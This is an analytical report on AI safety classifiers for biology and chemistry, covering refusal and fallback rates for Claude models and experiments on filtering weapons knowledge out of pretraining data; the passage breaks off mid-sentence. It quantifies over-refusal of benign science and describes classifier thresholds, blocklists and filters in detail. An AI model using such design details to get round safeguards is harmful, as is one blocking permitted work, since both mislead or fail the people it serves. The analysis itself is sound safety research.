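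Experts could read a sample of the flagged requests and label them. Many would be easy to label, such as a homework question or an obvious attempt to trick the model, but some would not. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a request that Anthropic's biology classifiers flagged in May 2026. A user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application to modify the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread, so that it would transmit more easily and evade immunity. Researchers have legitimate reasons to study these properties. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the company couldn't determine whether the intentions behind the work were benign or malicious. It closed the accounts partly because the users had hidden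 their location and purpose, which experts would not be able to tell from a single request.

### Who meets the classifier

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between users. At 0.05%, someone who sends 40 requests a day would be refused about once every 50 days if refusals were spread evenly. Suppose instead that 1% of requests concern professional biology or chemistry and that all the refusals fall there. One in 20 of those requests would be blocked, so someone who sends 40 of them a day would be refused about twice a day, while users in other fields would never be refused. The 1% is invented and the assumption is extreme, but the average is the same in both cases.

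Sharma and colleagues' measurements suggest that refusals do cluster in this way. In a random sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations that Claude had identified as being about chemistry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38 points they added on general traffic. The classifiers also made more mistakes on more specialised questions. They wrongly blocked 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, which are mostly school and college level, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

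Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance to attack. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the classifiers lacked the technical understanding to tell the questions apart, and they expect better models to reduce the problem. If so, a developer could reduce wrongful refusals by using more compute. However, the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' production system tends to flag harmless science, and this may carry over into the refusals that users see because the probe's score counts towards the final verdict. The 0.05% is an average over all users, so it can't show whether this happens.

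### Much broader classifiers in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available, with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (extracting a model's capabilities to train a competing model). At launch, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic said then that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were stricter than ideal.

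The 5% session rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05% request rate, because a session may contain many requests. If each request independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering a fallback, the chance of at least one would be 4.9% in a session of 100 requests and 39% in a session of 1,000. If sessions averaged only five requests, a 5% session rate would mean about 1% of requests, 20 times the earlier rate. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on a developer's blog, makes this point about agents, models that work through a task in many steps, often for hours. Every step passes through the classifier, so the session rate for a service with mostly short chats is a poor guide to the risk for a long automated job. Flags aren't independent, because one conversation about virology can trigger several, so these calculations show only how much it matters whether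 the rate is measured per session or per request.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false positives for biologists, but judged them preferable to holding the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from the weeks after the launch, gives an idea of the scale. The test put 120 MMLU questions to Fable 5, the first 15 from each of eight subjects, and the same questions to Opus 4.8 for comparison. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, as follows:

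| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are small, and the questions went through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so ordinary chat may have behaved differently. Even so, 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely if the true block rate for high-school biology were below about 80%. Sharma and colleagues' narrower classifiers had blocked only 1.50% of MMLU chemistry questions a year and a half earlier. The difference is mostly due to policy, since the new classifiers were supposed to catch nearly all biology and chemistry, whatever its purpose.

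Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to the weaker model, although the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, says such safeguards block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that a history of interest in biology could plausibly lead to refusals on every subject. Neither piece measures how often this happened, but the last claim has a plausible mechanism. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including its stored memory of the user, connected files and search results, so a biologist's notes could trigger a fallback on an unrelated question.

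In the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data to define harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly go through, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

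### What counts as a mistake

In describing the update, Anthropic divides requests into clearly benign, dual-use (useful for both good and harm) and clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to block dual-use and clearly harmful requests, along with a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic uses "false positives" to mean the very low-risk requests in this margin. Under this definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters cells counts as a correct decision if the subject is dual-use, even if the researcher's purpose is harmless.

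This helps to reconcile two statements in Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research, but also says that biology is among the categories where its classifiers have the lowest false positive rates, as of September 2026. Both can be true if most of the researchers whose work falls back are asking about subjects that the classifier is supposed to catch. Anthropic gives no numbers for these rates. The share of legitimate requests that the model does not answer, for whatever reason, would be more useful to researchers.

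Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to "expect high fallback rates" for cybersecurity, even though the model can help with routine security work. The anonymous test found no blocks on 15 computer security questions, probably because they cover concepts, while the classifiers detect practical tasks such as writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). Exam questions are therefore a poor guide to how often a working security specialist would be blocked.

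### Falling back to a weaker model

By September 2026 Anthropic had extended fallbacks to other models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists the strongest setting of Claude Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback" (September 2026). The trigger for a fallback and the model that then answers depend on the subject. The table combines information from the Fable page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers the two newest Opus models.

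| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or testing whether a system can be broken into | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 |
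| Some work on building leading language models, such as low-level code for certain AI chips | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

A fallback is better for the user than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. How much the user loses depends on how much worse the fallback model is at the task. In the system card for Fable 5, a document on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 in areas where its classifiers trigger, so users who chose Fable 5 in effect had the older model in those areas.

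Since August the weaker model for biology has been Opus 5, which narrows the gap with Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 looks marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. But Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to new discoveries. The loss from using Opus 5 instead of Fable 5 may therefore be close to zero for a short question and much larger for a project that runs for days.

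Cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that these fallbacks happen less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Users can also have Opus 5 scan source code for weaknesses, but scanning finished programs without the source code may trigger a fallback.

After a request falls back, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and any flagged text still in the conversation may trigger another fallback. The weaker model also has to read the whole conversation from the beginning, which takes time and compute, although Anthropic gives a credit for the extra reading. Developers using Anthropic's API get automatic fallback only if they set it up. Otherwise, the response stops. In the anonymous test, a block appeared as an error, which could halt a larger automated job.

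Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation or language-model classifiers block before the model has written anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a prompt of 19,323 tokens, the average in Sharma and colleagues' 2025 sample, would cost about 19 cents if billed in full. Anthropic doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, so users pay for these false positives on biology requests but not on security requests.

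Specialists can apply for an exemption. Anthropic runs one verification programme for life-science organisations and another for defensive cybersecurity, and both give access to models with fewer restrictions. As of September 2026, Opus 5.5 was not available through the cybersecurity programme. Verification shifts part of the burden from blocked requests to applications and checks, which an established company can handle more easily than a student or an independent researcher. The classifier's operator also learns who is making a request, which the text of the request does not show.

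## Pretraining experiments that filter whole documents

Researchers measure the effect of filtering by training at least one model from scratch on the full collection of text and another on the filtered collection. They then run the same tests on each model, covering both the forget domain and the retain domain. If everything else matches, a difference in scores comes either from the missing documents or from small random differences between training runs.

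The amount of training also has to match, because a model that trains on less text usually does worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues made up for the text they removed by repeating some of what remained. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, started from a larger pool of documents, so that the filtered collection held as many examples as the unfiltered one. A developer that already trains on all the good text it can find has no extra documents to draw on, so Anthropic's result may understate how much capability it would lose by filtering.

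Each comparison needs at least one extra training run. A run in O'Brien and colleagues' study took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and a $476,000 compute contract covered the project's pretraining. The expense probably explains why the published experiments use small models and few repeated runs.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

O'Brien and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text in a second phase called annealing. Scientific papers made up nearly a quarter of the second phase. The researchers included this much science so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP, which gave the filter something to remove.

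The filter has two stages, much like the cascades that developers use to check live traffic. The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick out terms from about 15,200 scientific papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as close to weapons knowledge. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses in a labelled set of biology papers. The list includes names of virus groups, such as "phlebovirus", and ordinary laboratory vocabulary, such as "vertebrate cells". Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the collection. This rule cleared 91.6% of the pretraining documents and 90.6% of those in the second phase.

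The second stage is a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads each document that the blocklist flagged, splitting long ones into pieces, and estimates the probability that each piece belongs to the target subject. The filter removes the document if the probability for any piece is above 0.0105. Even with this low threshold, the classifier stage kept almost half of the flagged documents in the second phase.

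O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. On a labelled test set, their blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They didn't measure its accuracy on the real training text, but results from another of their filters, which adds a classifier as a second stage, give a hint. When they raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. The classifier therefore gave only about one in nine of the flagged documents a better-than-even chance of belonging to the target. The documents removed in the second phase included a report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, both of which mentioned Covid-19. Filtering individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, would keep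 the rest of such a document.

### Compute used for filtering

O'Brien and colleagues say filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. Their itemised estimate for the most thorough version, which applies both stages to all the text, supports this.

| Step | Operations | Share of the filtering total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing artificial documents to train the classifier | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
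| Labelling real documents with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Training the classifier | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running the classifier on pretraining text | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Running the classifier on second-phase text | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | |

Training one model took 3.14 × 10²² operations, and filtering took 0.83% as many. That figure covers the whole pipeline except the blocklist, which runs on ordinary processors and was left out by the researchers as negligible. Running the classifier on the documents took about 0.25% as much compute as training the model. About two-thirds of the filtering total went into making training data for the classifier, an amount of compute that doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

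The blocklist saves compute by reducing the number of tokens the classifier processes. ModernBERT-Large has about 395 million parameters, so running it on all 550 billion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, would have taken about 1.4% of the training compute. Filtering's share also depends on training efficiency. These runs used 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six, mainly because the software recalculated activations to save memory. With six, filtering with the blocklist would have taken about 1.2% of the training compute.

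Filtering looks larger relative to training when measured in machine time. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the chip-hours needed to train one model. If nothing else was running on those chips, they were idle for most of that time, probably while other hardware searched and moved the text. Better software could reduce this figure, and one filtered dataset can be used to train several models. But a developer that rents chips by the hour also pays for idle time, so 0.83% may underestimate filtering's share of the bill.

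### Scores before and after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues used either the blocklist alone or the full two-stage filter in each of the two training phases, and tested every combination. Their "strong" filter uses the blocklist alone in both phases, and their "weak" filter adds the classifier in the second phase only. The table gives accuracy on the 868 WMDP biology questions that other models couldn't guess from the options, on a version that never shows the model the options side by side, and on MMLU. Chance is 25% on each.

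| Filter on pretraining text | Filter on second-phase text | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Both stages ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

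Every filtered model scored within two points of chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were shown, the filtered models kept at least half of their lead over chance, possibly because a model that sees all four answers can reject the implausible ones without knowing the right one. Hiding the options probably measures knowledge better, but a person misusing a model could also ask it to choose between options.

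A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed the exam-style text that teaches models how to answer such questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed the same, so it reflects missing knowledge more than unfamiliarity with the format. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one after further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject.

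The losses on harmless tests were small. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 points with the weak one, though the second figure is too small for the test to measure reliably. Elsewhere in the paper, what appear to be the two models behind that 0.1-point difference score 45.7% and 44.7%. The weak filter also seemed to raise the average over four general tests from 56.1% to 57.9%, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in one set of results and 51.9% in the other, so most of the apparent benefit could be noise.

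O'Brien and colleagues show scores for high-school and college biology only in a chart, and their claim that filtering did no apparent harm is about subjects other than biology. The overall MMLU scores give a rough check on where the loss fell. The researchers set aside four of the 57 subjects, the two in biology plus virology and medical genetics, as close to the removed text. If all subjects counted equally and the strong filter had harmed only these four, their scores would have had to fall by about 24 points each to lower the average by 1.7. That would leave the model close to guessing in biology. More likely, the filter also did some harm in neighbouring subjects such as medicine, or part of the 1.7-point drop is chance.

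### Replacing the removed text

In the second phase, the weak filter also replaced the documents it had removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, so the model lost text close to weapons knowledge but still trained on plenty of other science.

Judging by the MMLU scores, the second phase seems to matter a great deal, although it has only a tenth as many tokens as the first. Both models whose second-phase text went through only the blocklist scored 43.2%, whichever filter the researchers had used on the 500 billion first-phase tokens. The models whose second-phase text also went through the classifier scored 44.8% and 43.9%. The weak filter barely lowered MMLU scores, even though it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, most of them probably harmless.

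The experiment can't separate the effect of the replacement text from that of the weaker filter. The strong filter removed 9.36% of second-phase documents and the weak filter removed 4.96%, so the weakly filtered model's training data kept more science even before any replacement. A model trained with the weak filter but without replacement would settle the question, but none of the four filtered models in the table was trained that way. Replacement didn't bring back the knowledge the filters targeted. The weakly filtered model had the lowest WMDP score of all with the answer options shown, and with them hidden it scored only about two points above the strongly filtered one.

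### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built six kinds of classifier, ranging from a search for dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they instructed to flag text that broke a set of written rules. They had no labelled documents for comparing the classifiers, so they had Claude answer WMDP questions to produce harmful examples and MMLU chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones. They then calculated an F1 score for every classifier except the name search, which they had designed to catch only some of the harmful text. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the harmful documents and rarely flags harmless ones.

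Sonnet scored best, at 0.96, but using it on the whole collection would have taken too much compute. By the usual rule of thumb, classifying every document with a model as large as the one being trained would add about a third to the training compute. Chen and colleagues instead used a model they had fine-tuned for the task. It was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and scored 0.94.

The classifiers' F1 scores were a poor guide to how well they filtered pretraining data. Models trained on data from a two-step filter, which combined the small classifier with Sonnet, scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which they had compared the classifiers. Combining the small classifier with the search for dangerous names gave no consistent improvement, so they used the small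 classifier alone.

Their headline result is that filtering reduced harmful knowledge by 33%. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 percentage points. The 33% comes from comparing how far each model was above the 25% that guessing would give:

remaining share = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering removed one-third of the model's lead over chance. This is a fair way to describe a multiple-choice score, but it makes a small change look large. If each model either knew an answer or guessed at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in every 100 and the filtered one about 8. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points on each score. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction in the lead could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

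The researchers also varied the threshold above which the filter removes a document. A lower threshold removes more text, including more harmless science, and lowers the WMDP score further. Results on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions suffered most when filtering was too aggressive, while results for general prose, computer code and MMLU as a whole showed no clear harm. Mathematics results were too noisy to interpret, since filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others. At 0.939, the threshold that produced the 33% figure, results on the harmless tests did not get significantly worse. If Chen and colleagues chose this threshold after seeing the curves, a repeat of the experiment would probably give slightly worse results.

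### Losses too small to detect

"No significant drop" can mean that nothing changed or that the test was too small to show a change. MMLU has only 454 questions on high-school and college biology. Suppose that on a quarter of them, either the filtered or the unfiltered model is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of √(0.25/454), or about 2.3 points, so a true loss of four points would often fail to reach significance. Four more wrong answers in every 100 questions would matter to a biologist using the model.

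A better approach is to decide in advance how large a drop in capability would matter, then test whether a drop that large can be ruled out. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models predict hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On 3,000 non-viral proteins, filtering changed the prediction loss by no more than 0.008 at any model size, and the researchers could rule out a change larger than 0.02. On viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was around 0.4 at 650 million parameters.

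Filtering proteins is easier than filtering text because databases record which organism each protein comes from. A web page about vaccines has no such label and may contain both useful and dangerous facts. The protein result shows that very clean separation is possible when categories are clear, and it sets a target for text filters.

In the same study, the average effect of filtering hid large differences between virus families. Maiwald and colleagues compared 3-billion-parameter models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the average score over 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124. The score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. An average over harmless subjects can likewise hide a large loss in one speciality.

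Paired training also provides little evidence about tasks that nobody tested. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to hold conversations, and both teams measured knowledge of weapons with multiple-choice questions. Neither study shows how filtering would affect a researcher who uses a model to plan an experiment over several days. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss. In a post about the study, they say the small losses persuaded them that developers more often filter too little than too much. This may be true for general tests, but the evidence for biology is weaker.

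### Why the harmful losses differ

The two studies' results appear to differ most when Deep Ignorance's come from the harder versions of WMDP. The results are closer when Deep Ignorance's come from WMDP's full set of biology questions, as far as the two tests can be compared.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Lead over chance lost | Change in harmless scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% | No significant fall |
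| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% | MMLU down 0.1 to 1.0 points |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% | MMLU down 1.7 points |

The loss of harmful capability was at least four times as large in Deep Ignorance when measured in percentage points, but less than one and a half times as large as a share of what each unfiltered model could do. Much of the difference in points therefore comes from the models' starting scores. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by no more than that. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored above 50%.

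The filters also had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from WMDP's own labelled papers, which come from the same source as its questions, so their filter closely matched their test. Chen and colleagues used written rules about weapons, and the samples of flagged text they read matched what they meant to remove. Because WMDP's questions are only a proxy for weapons knowledge, a filter could remove actual weapons information, leave neighbouring science alone, and still barely change the score. For the same reason, the larger fall in score that O'Brien and colleagues found doesn't show that their filter would be better at keeping a dangerous recipe out of a model.

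A narrow filter should also remove less harmless knowledge, and Chen and colleagues' results fit this. But O'Brien and colleagues removed far more than they needed to, and their models still lost little on MMLU. This may be because general knowledge appears in many documents, so a model can learn it from those that remain, or because their models would have learned little specialised biology even without filtering. On the same WMDP questions, their unfiltered model scored 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scored 72.4%. A more capable model would have more specialised knowledge to lose, both harmful and harmless.

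Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the difference comes from scale. Results from the protein models suggest that scale matters for how much filtering reduces harmful capabilities. When Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as an unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

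## Experiments on token filtering and removable modules at several model sizes

The document-filtering studies on language models each used a single model size, so they can't show whether a larger model would lose more or less. Three other teams trained models at several sizes. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the training data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues, with models of up to 254 million parameters, and Roland and colleagues, with models of up to 5 billion, left the restricted text in but confined most of what the models learned from it to parameters that they could delete afterwards. All three teams report that removal works better as models grow, though each measured this differently. They all used harmless subjects as stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

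### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge rather than weapons knowledge because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to measure its loss. They also tested the models on biology, the subject closest to medicine, to check for unintended losses.

One of the labelled documents is an article about growing vegetables without soil, which mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. A token filter can remove the few words about disease and leave the rest.

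The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. In the sentence "The doctor prescribed ibuprofen and the patient slept," masking means that the training program ignores the model's error in predicting "ibuprofen", so the model isn't trained to produce the word. The model still uses the word to predict "slept", and may learn something about the drug that way. Removal also replaces "ibuprofen" with a placeholder, which prevents this indirect learning, but the model then has to predict the later words from a sentence with a missing word.

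To compare token and document filters, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each one removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a model of 521 million parameters at each setting. Whenever a token filter and a document filter raised loss on medical papers by the same amount, the token filter raised loss on biology papers less.

Token filtering's advantage over document filtering comes from keeping more harmless text, not from a more accurate classifier. The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 and the token classifier 0.89, each measured against its own kind of label. Even a perfect document classifier would discard the harmless sentences in every document it removed. This affects biology most, because harmless biology often shares a page with medicine.

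### From loss to compute slowdown

To express these losses as compute, researchers need to know how an unfiltered model's loss falls as its training compute rises. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%.

| Training compute (units) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the unfiltered model | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.916 |

Suppose a filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.60 on medical text. An unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10 = 100. If the filtered model's loss is 3.50, which is not in the table, researchers read the number of units from a line through the four points, drawn with both axes on logarithmic scales. The line gives 18.5 units, so the slowdown is 54.

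The penalty on a harmless subject is calculated from the same line. Suppose the table describes chemistry, and the filtered model's loss there is 2.925 instead of 2.916. The line gives about 935 units, so the penalty is 1 − 935/1,000, or 6.5%. Because a 0.3% difference in loss produces a 6.5% penalty, small errors in measuring the loss can create or hide a penalty of several percent. A 100-fold slowdown is far too large to be explained by measurement error.

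For their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text with token removal, against about 30 times with document filtering. They gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters, and 7,000 times less compute corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the largest model therefore did about as well with token removal as an unfiltered model of 21 million parameters, and about as well with document filtering as one of 330 million.

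The smallest model in Rathi and Radford's series had 61 million parameters, so a 21-million-parameter equivalent falls below the measured range. Unless they also trained smaller unfiltered models, the figure of 7,000 assumes that the trend line continues straight below that size. The 61-million-parameter model used about 1/870 of the compute of the largest one, so the measurements support a slowdown of at least about 870. The figure of 30 for document removal is well inside the measured range. Token removal was at least 25 times as effective as document removal on this measure, whether its figure is 870 or 7,000.

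### Why the slowdown grows with model size

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford describe this in terms of the slope of the line. If the unfiltered model's loss falls in proportion to C^−β, where C is training compute, and the filtered model's loss on medicine falls in proportion to C^−β′, then filtering makes β′ smaller than β. Setting the two losses equal gives

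equivalent compute ∝ C^(β′/β)

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β′/β)

Suppose that β′ is a third of β. When the developer multiplies training compute by 1,000, the equivalent compute grows 10-fold and the slowdown grows 100-fold. The filtered model therefore gets better at medicine even as it falls further behind the unfiltered one.

Roland and colleagues attach the same caveat to their scaling result, noting that their bigger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the subjects they were meant to lose. Someone who wants help with a weapon cares how much the model knows, not how far it trails a model that the developer never released. A rising slowdown therefore shows that filtering removes a growing share of what the model would have learned from extra compute, but not that the largest filtered model is the safest.

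Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the trend. A small model improves at virology mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so its further improvement depends more on text about virology, which the filter has removed.

### The cost in biology and elsewhere

Rathi and Radford also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions, after some extra training on how to answer them. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, one Indian and one American. On MMLU, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on the other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

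At this size, document filtering did about as well as token filtering on the harmless parts of MMLU but left the model with more medical knowledge. Token filtering's advantage in preserving biology knowledge appears instead in the loss measurements on the smaller models. One reason may be that exam scores are coarse and can hide a gap that is clear in the loss.

The measured loss in biology also depends on which subjects the testers classed as medicine. Rathi and Radford included virology, anatomy and medical genetics, so they treated lower scores in those subjects as a success. A geneticist or a vaccine researcher would consider some of that loss damage.

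The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade written answers to common health questions. Token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers at least tenfold, but it did not greatly worsen replies to ordinary instructions on other subjects.

Document filtering had a side effect similar to a classifier's false positives. Developers often want a model to decline questions on a restricted subject instead of inventing an answer, so Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so if a developer had released it in that state, users would have met wrongful refusals on every subject, even without a classifier.

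The researchers think a model trained with token filtering can easily refuse questions on the filtered subject because the words are unfamiliar to it. The same unfamiliarity made it worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble training it to answer questions on one and refuse questions on the other.

### Making the token labels

Labelled documents are easy to find, but there was no large collection of text in which each word was labelled as medical or not. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They used an existing set of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One Claude model described each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding features whose descriptions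 fitted badly, they had 600 medical features.

They marked a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features strongly (four standard deviations above the average). They then marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, however weakly, and repeated this until nothing changed. The second step matters for phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is medical by itself.

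Running this procedure on all the training text would have taken more compute per token than training the largest model. The researchers therefore labelled a sample of 128,000 documents, took 8.2 million tokens from it, and trained a small classifier to predict the labels. The classifier consists of two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, with a linear probe on their combined activations. It needs both directions because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security, and the words that show which is meant may come later.

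A version of the classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues also used for their filter, scored 0.81. A version using a pair of 61-million-parameter models trained from scratch on educational web pages scored 0.88, and increasing the size to 224 million parameters raised the score to 0.89. The small models built for the task therefore outperformed a larger general model and cost less to run.

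By the usual rule of thumb, a 224-million-parameter classifier needs about 450 million operations per token. Training the 1.8-billion-parameter model took about 10.8 billion operations per token, so labelling added roughly 4%, or 8% if 224 million is the size of each half of the pair. The share was only 0.83% in O'Brien and colleagues' study, but they trained a bigger model and used a word list so that their classifier didn't have to read most of the text. The same 224-million-parameter classifier would add less than 0.2% to the training of a model with 100 billion parameters, because its compute per token stays the same while the model's grows.

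When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removes more medical text but also more harmless text. Large enough models can still learn most of the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But in the experiments, which went up to 521 million parameters, the more aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

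A developer may not need to label individual tokens. The researchers had Claude label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of the text around it, and trained the classifier on those labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels. But the researchers relied throughout on labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building the most capable model available has no such labeller.

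### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Shilov and colleagues set out to address mislabeled training data. When a filter misses a harmful document, the model learns from it like any other. Their method, SGTM (selective gradient masking), reserves a small part of the model for the knowledge to be removed and arranges training so that this knowledge collects there.

In their main experiment, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's feed-forward block. (Attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately.) The training program treated text in three ways:

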